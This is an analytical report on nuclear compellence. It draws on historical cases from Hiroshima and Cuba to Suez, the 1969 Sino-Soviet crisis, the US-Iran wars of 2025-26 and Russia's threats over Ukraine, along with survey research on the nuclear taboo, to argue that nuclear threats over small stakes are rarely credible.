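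| 1962 | United States | Soviet Union | Remove the missiles from Cuba | Both | Yes |
| 1969 (June) | Soviet Union | China | Resume border talks | Selection | No |
| 1969 (August) | Soviet Union | China | Resume border talks | Selection | Yes |
| 1969 (October) | United States | Soviet Union, North Vietnam | End the Vietnam War | Selection | No |
| 1973 | United States | Egypt | Withdraw a request for American and Soviet troops | Surprise | No |
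| 2001–02 | India | Pakistan | Stop supporting terrorist groups and hand over twenty wanted men | Selection | No |

If Cuba counts as a surprise, two of the four surprise threats worked, compared with one of the six others. The difference is in the direction the theory predicts, but ten cases provide only weak support. The 30% success rate is just as fragile. Downes and Glaser say that two of the threats, Nixon's alert of October 1969 and the American note to Egypt, were so vague or badly handled that they barely qualify. Without them, the rate is three in eight. With all ten included but the August 1969 China case counted as a failure, it is one in five.

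The failures along the selection route are at least consistent with the idea that signals during the crisis matter. Khrushchev demanded that the Western powers leave Berlin but kept extending his deadlines and eventually dropped them, and American officials concluded that he did not mean it. India sent 800,000 troops to the Pakistani border after terrorists attacked the Indian parliament, then left them there for months. Indian leaders spoke of using nuclear weapons only in retaliation. Pakistan's president made superficial concessions and soon reversed them.

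Two of the three successes involved enormous stakes. Japanese leaders did not know the atomic bomb existed until one destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, killing at least 70,000 people. President Truman then warned that more would follow unless Japan surrendered. The United States had fought Japan for more than three years and had just shown that it would use the weapon, and Japan could not respond in kind. Few historians would call the American threat hard to believe, though they still disagree about how much the bomb contributed to Japan's surrender, because the Soviet Union invaded Manchuria on 9 August, the day of the Nagasaki bombing.

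Khrushchev had expected his missiles in Cuba to be working before the Americans noticed them, so the crisis caught him unprepared. Downes and Glaser conclude that he withdrew them because he expected an American invasion of the island that would grow into a nuclear war. Kennedy also made concessions, promising publicly not to invade and privately to remove American missiles from Turkey. In H-Diplo's *Roundtable XI-15*, Kyle Beardsley reviewed Sechser and Fuhrmann's 2017 book, *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy*, and used this crisis to ask whether some of its findings depend on an arbitrary choice of which state to call the challenger.

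Almost none of the threats in the table involve overwhelming force over modest stakes. Most of the demands were for something the target valued highly, such as a city, a war aim or a strategic position. The demand in the note to Egypt was small, but the threat was only a hint of war between the superpowers on Egyptian soil. The Soviet demand for border talks is the one clear case in the table of a nuclear threat over something modest.

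### Why success rates are hard to interpret

Selection can also distort the larger studies. Suppose a powerful state has disputes with 100 others, and 80 of them care so little that they give way before it makes a threat. The powerful state then threatens the remaining 20, and 14 refuse. Anyone counting only threats would record a 30% success rate, although the state got its way in 86 of the 100 disputes.

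Sechser and Fuhrmann checked whether nuclear states made unusually difficult demands, and found that 51% of their threats concerned territory or the other side's leadership, compared with 72% for other states. They tested high-stakes and low-stakes disputes separately, and nuclear states had no consistent advantage in either. They also used a statistical model that estimates the chance of making a threat together with the chance that it succeeds, and the results hardly changed.

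Downes and Glaser doubt that many states have conceded to a nuclear power before it made a nuclear threat. A target that expects such a threat can usually wait and concede if it comes. They add that concessions on anything important would be easy to see, and they know of none. This is convincing for large concessions but less so for small ones, because a government that quietly drops a minor complaint against a nuclear power may leave no record. Selection can instead inflate the success rate. If states don't make threats when they expect a refusal, the threats in the record are the more promising ones.

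Statistical controls have more trouble with selection that happened long before the crisis. Beardsley pointed out that ambitious states, and states in dangerous neighbourhoods, are more likely to build nuclear weapons. Such states may also pick harder fights. The Carnegie Endowment's *When Nuclear Superiority Isn't Superior* (2023) raises the possibility that a larger arsenal is a disadvantage in a crisis. Abby Fanlo and Lauren Sukin, whose work Downes and Glaser discuss, explain this possible disadvantage by selection. A weak state that does not back down at the start against a much stronger one probably cares a great deal about what is at stake.

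Success rates can also hide the effect of strength, because a stronger state may demand more. Suppose a weak state can inflict a harm of 10 and demands 1, while a strong state can inflict a harm of 100 and demands 10. The critical risk is one in ten for both targets. If both threats are equally believable, they should fail equally often, but the strong state gains ten times as much when it succeeds. None of these studies measures the size of demands well.

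Sechser's figures for ordinary military strength seem to show how an advantage can disappear from the success rate. Threateners that spent more on their armed forces than their targets did got full compliance 36% of the time, and those that spent less got it 60% of the time. Few people would conclude that military spending makes threats weaker. In an exchange on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, Kroenig argued that the data must be flawed if they imply that conventional strength does not matter. Sechser and Fuhrmann replied that bargaining theory predicts this result. Another contributor agreed, but pointed out that their reply also weakens their conclusion about nuclear weapons, since a nuclear advantage could disappear from the success rate in the same way.

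Sechser and Fuhrmann's best evidence against this is their list of failures. The United States failed to recover the *Pueblo*, to get Cambodia to release another ship, the *Mayaguez*, in 1975, and to free its diplomats in Tehran in 1979. Meeting any of these demands would have done the target little material harm. But a new revolutionary government in Tehran may have had a lot of pride and reputation to lose. The categories are also crude. A demand about how a government treats an ethnic group counts as a low-stakes matter of policy, even though governments have gone to war over less.

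The evidence therefore supports the fairly narrow conclusion that having nuclear weapons does not make a state's ordinary demands much more likely to succeed. It provides little information about how often a target would give in to an explicit nuclear threat over something small.

### The Soviet threats to China in 1969

On 2 March 1969 Chinese troops ambushed a Soviet patrol on Zhenbao (Damansky in Russian), an island in the Ussuri River, and killed about thirty soldiers. The two armies fought a larger battle there on 15 March. Mao Zedong apparently meant only to answer earlier Soviet provocations, and after the second battle he told his forces to stop. Soviet leaders did not know this and feared a much bigger attack. China had roughly twice as many divisions near the border as the Soviet Union did.

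The Soviet Union first used nuclear threats to deter, promising "crushing nuclear retaliation" in the army newspaper *Red Star*. When Beijing kept ignoring proposals to reopen border talks, Moscow turned to compellence. It asked China only to negotiate, not to give up any land.

In June, nuclear-capable Soviet bombers moved to the Far East and practised attacks on mock-ups of Chinese nuclear sites. Mao still turned down a proposal for high-level meetings in July. He did not think the Soviets cared much about settling the border, and he doubted that a few nuclear strikes could defeat a country as large as China. Moscow also refused to acknowledge the threats publicly.

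In mid-August Soviet diplomats began asking other governments, including the American one, how they would react to an attack on China's nuclear facilities. On 27 August Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, told reporters about the enquiries. The same day the Chinese leadership put Zhou Enlai, the premier, in charge of moving people and industry out of the big cities, and the next day it ordered the border provinces to mobilise. City residents dug shelters, and Mao worried that a single bomb on Beijing could kill the whole leadership.

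Zhou met Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, at Beijing airport on 11 September. China still refused to negotiate until Moscow admitted that the border rested on "unequal" treaties. But Kosygin had not ruled out a strike, and five days later a Russian journalist with KGB ties wrote in a London newspaper that Soviet weapons were aimed at China's nuclear sites. On 7 October China dropped its condition and agreed to negotiate.

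*Standoffs* lists this demand among the failures because China complied only after some fighting, but it counts as a success under the looser definition. Downes and Glaser quote a later chapter of Sechser and Fuhrmann's book that calls it a "feeble" success at most, since China conceded nothing once the talks began. They reply that the threat was meant to bring China to the table and did so. Hyun-Binn Cho, a political scientist, offers a rival explanation, that China wanted talks with Moscow partly to draw closer to Washington, after Romanian diplomats told it that Nixon was interested. Cho accepts that the August threat had an immediate effect, and Downes and Glaser note that the Chinese record of the key meeting with the Romanians does not mention Nixon's message. Fear of attack is the better explanation, because Chinese leaders were evacuating cities before they made their concessions.

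So a threat of nuclear attack did win something small. Whether that counts against the argument depends on the stakes. Moscow asked only for talks, but it believed that without them it might face a war with a country whose numbers could overwhelm its army. The loss from letting a refusal pass, B, was therefore much larger than the demand suggests.

The loss from carrying out the threat, C, was also smaller than usual. China had only a small nuclear arsenal, and Soviet leaders thought they could destroy it in a first strike. The strike would have given them a neighbour without nuclear weapons, which was worth having whether or not China ever agreed to talk. C would still have been large, because both governments expected the Soviet army to get stuck in an endless war in China.

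The evidence that the stakes were large in this case does not depend on the threat having worked. If it did, the argument could explain away any successful threat. The Soviet alarm dates from March, five months before any threat worked. Mao's behaviour is also evidence. In June he believed the stakes were modest and ignored the threat. By late August he believed that the Soviets might really attack, and he gave way to the same demand from a state with the same arsenal. However, the second threat was also more explicit, Soviet troops had ambushed a Chinese patrol in Xinjiang on 13 August, and the Soviet air force in the Far East had stood down, as air forces often do before an attack, so this case alone cannot show which of these changes made him give way.

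The small size of the demand also helped, because even a moderate fear of attack was enough to make agreeing to talk worthwhile for China. Its leaders were not confident that complying would make them safe, and they kept preparing for a surprise attack until the talks opened on 20 October. The Soviet Union then stopped making nuclear threats and made most of the concessions in the negotiations that followed.

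## Retaliation, destruction of the thing demanded, and cheaper alternatives

The target of a threat can have three reasons to doubt it, though each is missing in some disputes. The first is retaliation, which for most states making such threats is a large part of C, the loss from carrying out the threat. Moscow was an exception in 1969, when it thought it could destroy China's few nuclear weapons before China could use them. The second is that a nuclear strike tends not to produce the thing demanded, and the third is that a strong state normally has something less drastic to try first.

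### Retaliation

Downes and Glaser distinguish the threatener's own vulnerability from the balance of losses, which people often focus on when they discuss retaliation. The distinction matters most when the demand is small. In Slantchev's version of the missile crisis, the Americans decided by comparing their own losses. A threatener would decide the same way if its war would kill 50 million people in the target country and 5 million of its own. Building enough extra warheads to kill 100 million there would double its advantage in the balance, but it would still lose the same 5 million.

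A better balance helps the threatener if it means the threatener would suffer less. Accurate missiles that can hit the other side's weapons on the ground would lower C, and so would good defences. Kroenig's argument that the side with less to lose can run greater risks is strongest in this case. But Downes and Glaser argue that a larger arsenal gives no real advantage in bargaining when each side is sure to have enough weapons left to destroy everything the other values.

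Kennedy had overwhelming nuclear and conventional superiority in October 1962, but he believed that attacking Cuba would lead to a nuclear war, and that the damage to the United States would far exceed what was at stake. The missiles in Cuba mattered far more to him than a captured ship would have.

A threatener might hope to escape retaliation by striking first. Suppose the target has 20 warheads and the threatener has a 95% chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the probability of destroying all 20 is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so at least one warhead survives about 64% of the time. Even at 99% per warhead, there is an 18% chance that at least one survives. Suppose losing a city is 10,000 times worse than giving up the ship. If any surviving warhead would destroy a city, which overstates the risk because some would not reach one, the threatener needs to be about 99.9995%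 sure of destroying each warhead before an attack makes sense.

This reason for doubt mostly disappears when the target has no nuclear weapons and no nuclear-armed protector, as with Japan in 1945. It is also weaker when the threatener has little left to lose, for instance because its government is about to fall, or when the target is already doing all the damage it can. It can't fully explain the *Pueblo* case, because North Korea had no nuclear weapons and, despite its defence treaties with the Soviet Union and China, could hardly count on either to start a nuclear war on its behalf.

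### Destroying the thing demanded

A nuclear attack on North Korea might well have killed the *Pueblo*'s crew and sunk the ship. *Standoffs* points out that coercion often means taking territory, rescuing hostages or freeing people from a conqueror, and that nuclear weapons can do none of these.

Britain faced this problem in 1982, when Argentina, which had no nuclear weapons, seized the Falkland Islands. Several British warships initially carried nuclear depth bombs as part of their normal equipment. According to the Responsible Statecraft article *Turns out having nukes provided the US very little leverage*, British officials never seriously considered threatening to use nuclear weapons, and the Argentines did not expect them to. A nuclear attack on the Argentine garrison would have contaminated the islands and killed many of the roughly 1,800 inhabitants Britain was trying to free. Britain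 could have threatened the Argentine mainland instead. But destroying a city there would not have removed the garrison, so Britain sent soldiers to retake the islands.

A threat to take something by force is easier to believe because the threatener gains from carrying it out. Suppose a state demands a valley that it values at 20, and its army could take the valley with losses equivalent to 12. After a refusal, attacking would leave the state 8 better off, so it would attack even if it could back down without embarrassment. If it could only bomb the other side's cities, it would suffer the same losses and gain nothing. If the bombing also ruined the valley, the state would lose its chance of getting it later by negotiation.

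When the threat is only to punish, the target can do nothing and wait. Once an army has taken the valley, the target must either accept the loss or fight a bigger war. *Threading the Needle*, an article on conventional coercion between nuclear powers, argues that a state can win this way if it can take its objective in a limited operation and its nuclear forces would survive an attack. Survivable nuclear forces discourage the target from fighting the bigger war. The article predicts that such opportunities will be rare, because limits on where, how long and with what the army fights keep the war small but also make it harder to win.

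None of this applies when the threatener wants something gone. If a state demands that its neighbour dismantle a weapons factory, bombing the factory achieves the same result. Nuclear weapons are better than conventional ones at destroying deeply buried or hardened targets, but *Standoffs* considers such missions extremely rare. Demands that the target stop an activity are an intermediate case. Enough destruction will stop almost any activity, but ending a minor nuisance this way would mean destroying far more than the nuisance.

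### Cheaper alternatives

So far we have assumed that a threatener who is refused must either carry out the threat or back down. Most powerful states have other options, such as a blockade, an air raid or an invasion. The table compares what two states, identical except that one has a strong army, would lose by choosing each option after a refusal.

| Threatener's loss from | Strong army | Weak army |
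|---|---|---|
| Backing down | 100 | 100 |
| Conventional attack | 30 | 150 |
| Nuclear attack | 80 | 80 |
| Least bad choice | Conventional attack | Nuclear attack |

Both states prefer a nuclear attack to backing down, so by the simple comparison of B and C both nuclear threats are credible. But the strong state would not carry out its threat, because a conventional attack is a better way for it to avoid backing down. The weak state has no such alternative. Military strength therefore makes a state's worst threat harder to believe. A target that refuses the strong state can still expect a conventional attack, but the nuclear threat adds little to what it already feared.

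The conventional option has this effect only if its expected losses are low. Downes and Glaser note that a state might expect to win a conventional war but with losses so heavy that a nuclear threat becomes believable, as when the United States faced an invasion of Japan in 1945. They expect this only when the stakes are large, because otherwise the state would not be considering such a war.

A small nuclear weapon may also be an alternative to a very large one. *Was Iran About to Get Nuked?*, a 2026 commentary from Grammar of War, gives the example of the American B61 bomb, which can be set to explode with about 2% of the force of the Hiroshima bomb. Having such weapons makes a state's threat to use nuclear weapons more believable, but makes its threat to destroy a whole country less believable.

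Russia's war in Ukraine offers some support for the other column of the table. Russia expected a quick victory in 2022, and few people thought nuclear weapons would matter much. When the army got bogged down, the United States came to see Russian nuclear use as more likely, though still not likely. Russia had lost its alternative to nuclear use, an easy conventional victory. But B had also risen, because defeat would have hurt Putin much more than never having invaded, and it is hard to tell which change worried American officials more.

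Having no alternative does not by itself make a nuclear threat believable. If the weak state in the table lost only 50 by backing down, it would back down instead of using nuclear weapons.

### Suez, 1956

In July 1956 Gamal Abdel Nasser, Egypt's president, nationalised the Suez Canal. Britain, France and Israel attacked Egypt at the end of October to regain the canal and drive Nasser from power. The Soviet Union, which was crushing the Hungarian uprising, stayed out for the first week. On 5 November Nikolai Bulganin, the Soviet premier, wrote to the British and French prime ministers, Anthony Eden and Guy Mollet, telling them to stop the attack.

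Keesing's Record of World Events' *Marshal Bulganin's Messages to President Eisenhower* (1956) reprints Bulganin's letters to Eden and Mollet. He asked Eden what position Britain would have been in if stronger states with every kind of modern weapon had attacked it, and wrote that such states could use rockets instead of sending a navy or an air force. His letter to Mollet did not mention rockets, only "modern and terrible means of destruction." In both letters he declared that the Soviet Union was determined to use force to crush the aggressors, but he did so directly after mentioning a Soviet proposal for joint military action with the United States and other members of the United Nations. The White House called the proposal an "unthinkable suggestion" and rejected it the same day.

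The wording made the threat easy to abandon. Bulganin had asked a question about rockets without promising to fire any, and he could blame the Americans if no joint force ever sailed.

Downes and Glaser write that the Soviet Union lacked the nuclear capability to strike the countries it threatened, but American intelligence agencies thought otherwise on the day the letters arrived. According to their estimate, which appeared in the CIA's *Current Intelligence Bulletin* (1956), the Soviet Union had atomic-armed missiles with a range of 800 nautical miles, which could reach Britain if launched from Eastern Europe. Even so, the agencies thought an all-out attack on Britain or France highly unlikely, and they saw no sign that Soviet forces were preparing to fight outside the Communist bloc. They thought the letters were meant to cause alarm, win Moscow the credit for a settlement, and distract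 attention from Hungary. If the agencies were right about the missiles, the Soviet Union was able to strike Britain but unwilling to do so.

The risk of retaliation was one good reason for Moscow not to carry out its threat. Britain had atomic bombs. Britain and France were also both members of NATO, so a Soviet attack on either could have meant war with the United States, which was far ahead of the Soviet Union in nuclear weapons.

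The Soviet Union could not easily have used its weapons to end the invasion of Egypt. The United States estimated that the 800-mile missiles could not reach Egypt. Even if they could have, an atomic strike on the invading troops would have hit the country Moscow claimed to be protecting. Striking London might have ended the invasion, but only by starting a world war.

Moscow did lack an easy conventional alternative. Short-range Soviet bombers could have reached the fighting only on one-way missions, and the CIA saw little chance that new military aid could get to Egypt. By the reasoning in the table, this should have made the nuclear threat more believable, but it was not enough, because the Soviet Union had little to lose if Britain and France ignored the letters. Downes and Glaser conclude that Moscow was bluffing, and say that sources with access to Soviet records confirm this.

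Yet the timing makes the threat look like a success. On 6 November, one day after the letters, Britain and France accepted a ceasefire on terms that, according to the CIA's *Central Intelligence Bulletin* (1956), were considerably worse than those they had demanded the day before. Sechser also lists Suez as a success in his collection of threats. Eden told Parliament that Bulganin's language had made him think of sending the letter back, and Mollet doubted that threats would bring peace. Neither reply proves much, since a frightened government would also want to look unimpressed.

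Other pressures explain the ceasefire better than the letters do. Britain was losing the dollar reserves it needed to support the pound, and the Eisenhower administration, which had opposed the invasion from the beginning, would not help while the fighting continued. Almost all scholars attribute the decision to this economic pressure. Eden also faced furious opposition at home. On the evening of 5 November, Israel agreed unconditionally to stop fighting, which removed the official reason for the British and French landings, to separate the two armies. The letters may have increased American anxiety and therefore American pressure, but that pressure already existed.

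### The United States and Iran, 2025 and 2026

The United States has fought Iran twice since June 2025. That month it joined Israel in bombing Iranian nuclear facilities, and President Trump demanded "unconditional surrender." The Council on Foreign Relations commentary *Trump's Iran Attack Was Impressive* called that unlikely and predicted that Iran would wait its enemies out. Iran fired back at Israel and at an American air base in Qatar.

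The second war began on 28 February 2026. American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and many of its senior commanders. According to the Stimson Center, Trump's stated goals included eliminating Iran's missiles, destroying its navy and preventing it from ever acquiring a nuclear weapon, and within days he again called for unconditional surrender. Iran attacked Israel, American bases and energy installations around the Persian Gulf, and closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes.

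Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, but it could still do a lot of damage. Chatham House's *The wishful thinking behind the war with Iran* (2026) describes how Iran chose targets such as ports and energy plants, where each strike would have outsized economic and political effects. Because Iran was already retaliating this way, fear of retaliation gave Washington less reason than usual to hold back its nuclear weapons. Washington still had two strong reasons to do so. It had an enormous conventional force in action, and it wanted ships to pass safely through a strait, which destroying Iranian cities would not have achieved while anyone was left to lay mines or launch drones.

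On 7 April Trump came close to an explicit nuclear threat when he warned that a "whole civilization will die tonight" unless Iran agreed to a deal that included reopening the strait. *Trump warns a 'whole civilization will die tonight'* (Mroue, Gambrell and colleagues, 2026) reported that Iranian officials were urging young people to form human chains around power plants, and that airstrikes hit two bridges and a train station the same day. Human chains would have been useless against a nuclear attack, so the officials seem to have expected conventional bombing. Grammar of War argues that Trump's earlier threats to bomb energy and other infrastructure made the larger threat harder to take seriously. The White House then denied that it was considering using nuclear weapons (Middle East Eye, *White House denies it is considering using nuclear weapons in Iran*, 2026).

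AP's *US–Iran nuclear timeline* records a fragile ceasefire and an interim agreement to reopen the strait by mid-June. The two governments signed a memorandum that month. According to AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026), Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium, and the United States would waive sanctions without ending them permanently. Both sides made concessions, but the deal did not hold. In late November ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) reported stalled talks, continuing strikes, an American naval blockade and Iranian attacks on shipping. *Trump and Tehran gamble on time as Iran war stalemate deepens* (Nakhoul and Irish, 2026) described each side as acting as though time favoured it. On 5 December PBS News' *Iran says war with U.S. remains volatile* (2026) reported that no end to the war was in sight.

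Responsible Statecraft found no public evidence that Iran's leaders considered an American nuclear attack a realistic possibility during the fighting, though their private discussions may have been different. Alireza Salimi, an Iranian lawmaker, said that in the circumstances the strait was "more valuable to us than a nuclear bomb," presumably because Iran could actually use it.

However, the American demands were not modest. Unconditional surrender could have meant the end of the Iranian government, so D was close to the worst its leaders could suffer. They had reason to refuse even if they thought a nuclear attack quite likely. The narrower demand to reopen the strait would also have deprived Iran of its best means of putting pressure on Washington.

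## Allies, outside powers and the nuclear taboo

Even when the target of a nuclear threat cannot strike back, other governments can punish the country that carries it out. North Korea in 1968 and Argentina in 1982 had no nuclear weapons, but the United States and Britain could still have lost allies, trading partners and reputation by using theirs. Those losses are part of C, the loss from carrying out a threat. They don't depend on the target's strength, so they matter most when the target is weak.

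### What other governments can do

An ally can refuse the use of its bases or airspace. In 1986 France and Spain would not let American bombers cross their territory on the way from Britain to Libya, so the bombers took a longer route, which required little more than extra fuel and time. That raid used conventional bombs. An ally has a stronger reason to refuse if it expects the enemy to retaliate against the bases, and it could also leave the alliance.

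States outside the dispute can respond with sanctions or by arming themselves. If a nuclear power destroyed a city to recover a ship, every government without nuclear weapons would have to consider whether its own small disputes could end the same way. Some would build nuclear weapons or seek a protector that had them. The attacker would then face more nuclear-armed states for decades, which would be worse than losing the ship.

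Rival nuclear powers could also cite the precedent, which would be worse if the dispute were small. Using the bomb over a captured ship would set a precedent for almost any disagreement between governments, while using it to end a world war would set one for world wars. The outside reaction is therefore likely to be stronger when the demand is smaller, even if the weapon and the number of dead are the same.

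Outside powers can also make a state more willing to carry out a threat. An ally that relies on the state's protection may want it to follow through, which adds to B, the loss from backing down. But allies seldom want a nuclear war over something minor. During the Quemoy crises the British government worried much more that Washington would fight over the island than that it would abandon it. A friendly power can also reduce the punishment for carrying out a threat. Chyba points out in *Nuclear Deterrence After Ukraine Review* that the "no-limits" partnership Russia had with China before it invaded Ukraine in 2022 could lessen the effect of Western sanctions.

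Outside reaction makes a threat harder to believe only to the extent that it penalizes carrying the threat out. Suppose other governments would impose a loss of 20 on a state for making a nuclear threat and a further 50 for carrying it out. The 20 may discourage the state from making the threat. But if the target refuses to comply, the state bears the 20 whether it attacks or backs down, so only the 50 affects its choice.

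### Truman, Attlee and the bomb in Korea

In late November 1950 Chinese armies attacked the American-led United Nations forces in North Korea and drove them into a long retreat. On 30 November President Truman told a press conference that the United States would take whatever steps were necessary. A reporter asked whether that included the atomic bomb. Truman answered that it included "every weapon that we have," and, when pressed, that there had always been active consideration of its use. He added that he did not want to see it used. He also seemed to say that the commander in the field would decide. Within hours the White House explained that only the president could authorise the bomb and that he had not done so.

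Truman had made no demand and set no deadline, so this was hardly a compellent threat, but it still caused alarm in London. About a hundred Labour members of parliament signed a letter of protest, and Clement Attlee, the prime minister, announced that he would fly to Washington, where he met Truman between 4 and 8 December.

Britain had more to fear than most allies because American bombers had been in England since the Berlin blockade of 1948, and the Soviet Union, which had tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, would have had good reason to attack their bases. Attlee also feared that a war with China would tie down the American forces that protected Western Europe. He wanted a promise that the United States would not use the bomb without consulting Britain. Truman gave him an assurance in private, but Truman's advisers objected to putting it in writing. In the communiqué, Truman said only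 that he hoped the world situation would never call for the bomb and that he wished to keep the prime minister informed.

Attlee therefore went home without a veto. Truman had other reasons for not using the bomb. The United States had only about three hundred, which its generals wanted to keep for a war with the Soviet Union, and Korea offered few good targets. It is hard to say how much Attlee influenced his decision.

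The visit is better evidence of how strong the reaction would likely have been. If a few unplanned answers to reporters could bring a prime minister across the Atlantic, an actual bomb would have put the alliance under far greater strain. The crisis also involved an army in full retreat, a much larger matter than a ship. In January 1952, a joint statement gave Britain a formal say over the bases by making their use in an emergency a joint decision.

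American policymakers also worried about opinion in Asia. The historian Matthew Jones found that they feared another nuclear attack on an Asian people would make the United States look racist (cited in Schwartz 2024).

### Taboo and tradition

Nina Tannenwald, an American political scientist, argues that a widely shared norm against using nuclear weapons first, which she calls the nuclear taboo, restrains governments more strongly than fear of such reactions. In its strict form, the taboo forbids use in any circumstances, and people find the idea of using nuclear weapons so repugnant that they do not even consider it. Schwartz writes that the taboo can work through decision-makers' consciences, opinion at home or opinion abroad. As part of her evidence, Tannenwald cites the United States' decision not to use nuclear weapons against the Vietcong, who could not have retaliated in kind.

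T. V. Paul, another political scientist, prefers to call the non-use of nuclear weapons a "tradition." He argues that governments have refrained mostly because they fear damaging their reputations and setting a dangerous precedent, and that the habit has grown stronger with each year it has lasted. But a government can break a tradition if it has enough reason to.

Leaders may refuse to use nuclear weapons because they think it is wrong or because they fear the consequences, and the two motives can look the same to outsiders. Suppose a leader could be sure that no ally would object and no neutral state would arm itself. A leader who had held back out of fear could now go ahead, but one who thought it wrong to burn a city would still refuse. Moral objections can also restrain leaders who don't share them, because they may fear the reaction of people who do.

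A target does not need to know which motive restrains the threatener, as long as one of them is strong. It does need to know whether the threatener has little left to lose abroad. A government already under heavy sanctions, with no friends to offend, has less reason to fear a backlash, so only conscience is left to restrain it.

### What survey experiments have found

Since the early 2010s, researchers have tested whether ordinary people regard nuclear use as taboo. They describe an imaginary crisis, randomly vary one detail between groups, and ask respondents whether they would want a nuclear strike. If respondents held the taboo, changing the advantages and disadvantages of a strike should have little effect on their answers.

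Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013), in *Atomic Aversion*, asked Americans about a terrorist group with a hidden laboratory for making a nuclear weapon. The United States could destroy it with a conventional or a nuclear strike, and either would kill the same number of civilians. When both had a 90% chance of success, only about a fifth of respondents preferred the nuclear strike. When the conventional strike's chance fell to 45%, about half did. Those who still opposed nuclear use seemed to do so mainly because they feared that other states would follow the example and use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies, a reason closer to Paul's account than to Tannenwald's.

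Sagan and Valentino (2017) gave respondents a much grimmer choice in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*. In their scenario, Iran had started a war by attacking an American ship. The United States could march on Tehran and lose about 20,000 more soldiers, or bomb an Iranian city to shock the government into surrender. The scenario copies the choice Truman is often said to have faced in 1945.

The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives* reports that 55.6% of respondents preferred a nuclear strike that killed 100,000 Iranian civilians to continuing the invasion, and 47.7% preferred one that killed two million. At either death toll, about 59% said they would support the president if he had already chosen the strike. Stanford News (2017) quotes Sagan as saying that the public's support for sparing civilians is "shallow and easily overcome by the pressures of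 war."

Later experiments have mostly varied the country asked, the country attacked or the information given.

| Study | Who answered | What changed | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press and colleagues, 2013 | Americans | Chance that a conventional strike would work | Support for a nuclear strike rose sharply as the alternative got worse |
| Sagan and Valentino, 2017 | Americans | Number of Iranian civilians killed | About 59% would back the president at either 100,000 or two million dead |
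| Sukin, 2020 | Americans and South Koreans | Nuclear threats by Russia or North Korea | Majorities opposed using nuclear weapons first |
| Dill and colleagues, 2022 | Americans, British, French and Israelis | Military advantage of a nuclear strike | Majorities or near majorities would approve if the strike helped enough |
| Smetana and Onderco, 2023 | Russians | Nuclear or conventional attack in a war with NATO | People disapproved more of the nuclear attack |
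| Schwartz, 2024 | Americans and Indians | Country that carries out the strike | Allies' strikes were as acceptable as one's own |

The respondents who opposed first use were thinking about nuclear-armed enemies, so fear of retaliation could explain their answers, which is why Schwartz calls these fairly easy tests of the norm. Other researchers have lowered support for nuclear use by reminding people of ethical rules, describing civilian injuries vividly, or telling them that respected leaders were opposed. People do have scruples, but a taboo should not vary with circumstances as these do.

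*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) draws on online experiments, begun in 2019, that used variations of the Iran scenario to examine political identity, the wish to punish, and differences between men and women. It concludes that people have no general approach to nuclear weapons in war, and that much depends on context and personal quirks. A target should therefore be careful about assuming that the leader it faces shares the norm against nuclear use.

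NSC-68, an American policy paper of April 1950, predicted that a nuclear war would trouble Western Europeans even more than Americans, and many policymakers still expect allied publics to recoil. Schwartz ran three experiments in the United States and one in India that described the same crisis and varied only which country used the weapon. Support did not fall when that country was an ally or partner. In Lawfare, Schwartz reports that between 37% and 54% of respondents supported nuclear use by a foreign country. Support was lower when the country was not a friendly one, but respondents also liked such countries' conventional attacks less.

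This weakens the argument that an alliance would break up in moral disgust, but it doesn't remove Attlee's reasons for going to Washington. None of the hypothetical targets in Schwartz's survey had nuclear weapons, and the respondents were in no danger of having their own country bombed in return, which was what worried Attlee. Governments also have to make decisions about bases and treaties, which is harder than expressing approval or disapproval in a survey.

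### Why the norm matters most in small disputes

The common reading of these surveys is that people drop the taboo once something important is at stake, and that seems right. But this report is about disputes over smaller stakes, where even a weak norm may be enough to make nuclear threats hard to believe.

Suppose a nuclear power faces an enemy that cannot retaliate. A nuclear strike would cost it 5 in weapons, effort and lost trade with the target. Allies, neutral states and the leaders' own scruples would add another 50, so C is 55. If the dispute is about a captured ship, backing down might cost it 10, so it would attack if C were only 5 but backs down because C is 55. If it is instead losing a major war, backing down might cost it 1,000, and it would attack even with the extra 50.

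The norm against using nuclear weapons settled the matter of the *Pueblo*, but anyone who looked only at the losing war would conclude that the norm was worthless. The survey scenarios are much closer to the losing war. Respondents had to choose between a nuclear strike and either 20,000 dead Americans or a terrorist bomb. Far fewer lives were at stake over the *Pueblo*.

In the 2013 experiment, when conventional weapons would have worked just as well against the terrorists' laboratory, about four in five respondents did not choose the nuclear strike. This is the closest the surveys come to a small dispute, but it is only indirect evidence because the laboratory was a serious threat. It suggests that most people want a good military reason before they will accept nuclear weapons, and a strong state with a small grievance rarely has one.

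The nuclear taboo protects a small state only if the leader threatening it has scruples or fears people who do, and the 2026 experiments suggest that some people are more punitive than others. A small dispute can also become a large one if a leader has staked his position at home on the outcome, because B may then rise past 55 even if the ship is worth little.

### Russia's nuclear threats over Ukraine

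Russia's threats over Ukraine have tested these arguments since 2022. When Russia invaded on 24 February, President Putin threatened anyone who stood in his way with consequences they had "never seen." Three days later he ordered Russia's strategic nuclear forces to a higher state of readiness.

Voice of America, the US government broadcaster, counted 135 Russian nuclear threats by December 2024. Perkovich (2026), in *How to Assess Nuclear ‘Threats’ in the Twenty-First Century*, thinks only one was serious. He asks whether the threat came from the person who can order a launch, whether it contained a clear demand, whether the state's losses met its own published conditions for nuclear use, whether the state had to act at once, and whether it was making physical preparations. Most of the 135 were reminders that Russia had nuclear weapons, and Western officials usually announced that they saw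 no sign of preparations to use them.

The exception came in the autumn of 2022, when Ukrainian troops were routing the Russian army in the Kharkiv and Kherson regions. On 21 September Putin said Russia would use all available weapons to defend its territorial integrity and added, "This is not a bluff." At the end of the month he announced the annexation of four Ukrainian regions. According to Perkovich, American intelligence agencies told President Biden that the chance of nuclear use was up to 50% if Russian lines failed dramatically and Russia's control of Crimea was in doubt.

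That estimate was conditional on a collapse, so if Biden thought there was one chance in five of that happening, the overall risk would have been at most 10%. Russian forces did not collapse. In November they withdrew in good order from the city of Kherson, which Putin had declared part of Russia six weeks before, and he did not use nuclear weapons. His threat had seemed to cover the city, so the withdrawal showed that he would accept at least one loss of annexed land, but not what he would have done about Crimea.

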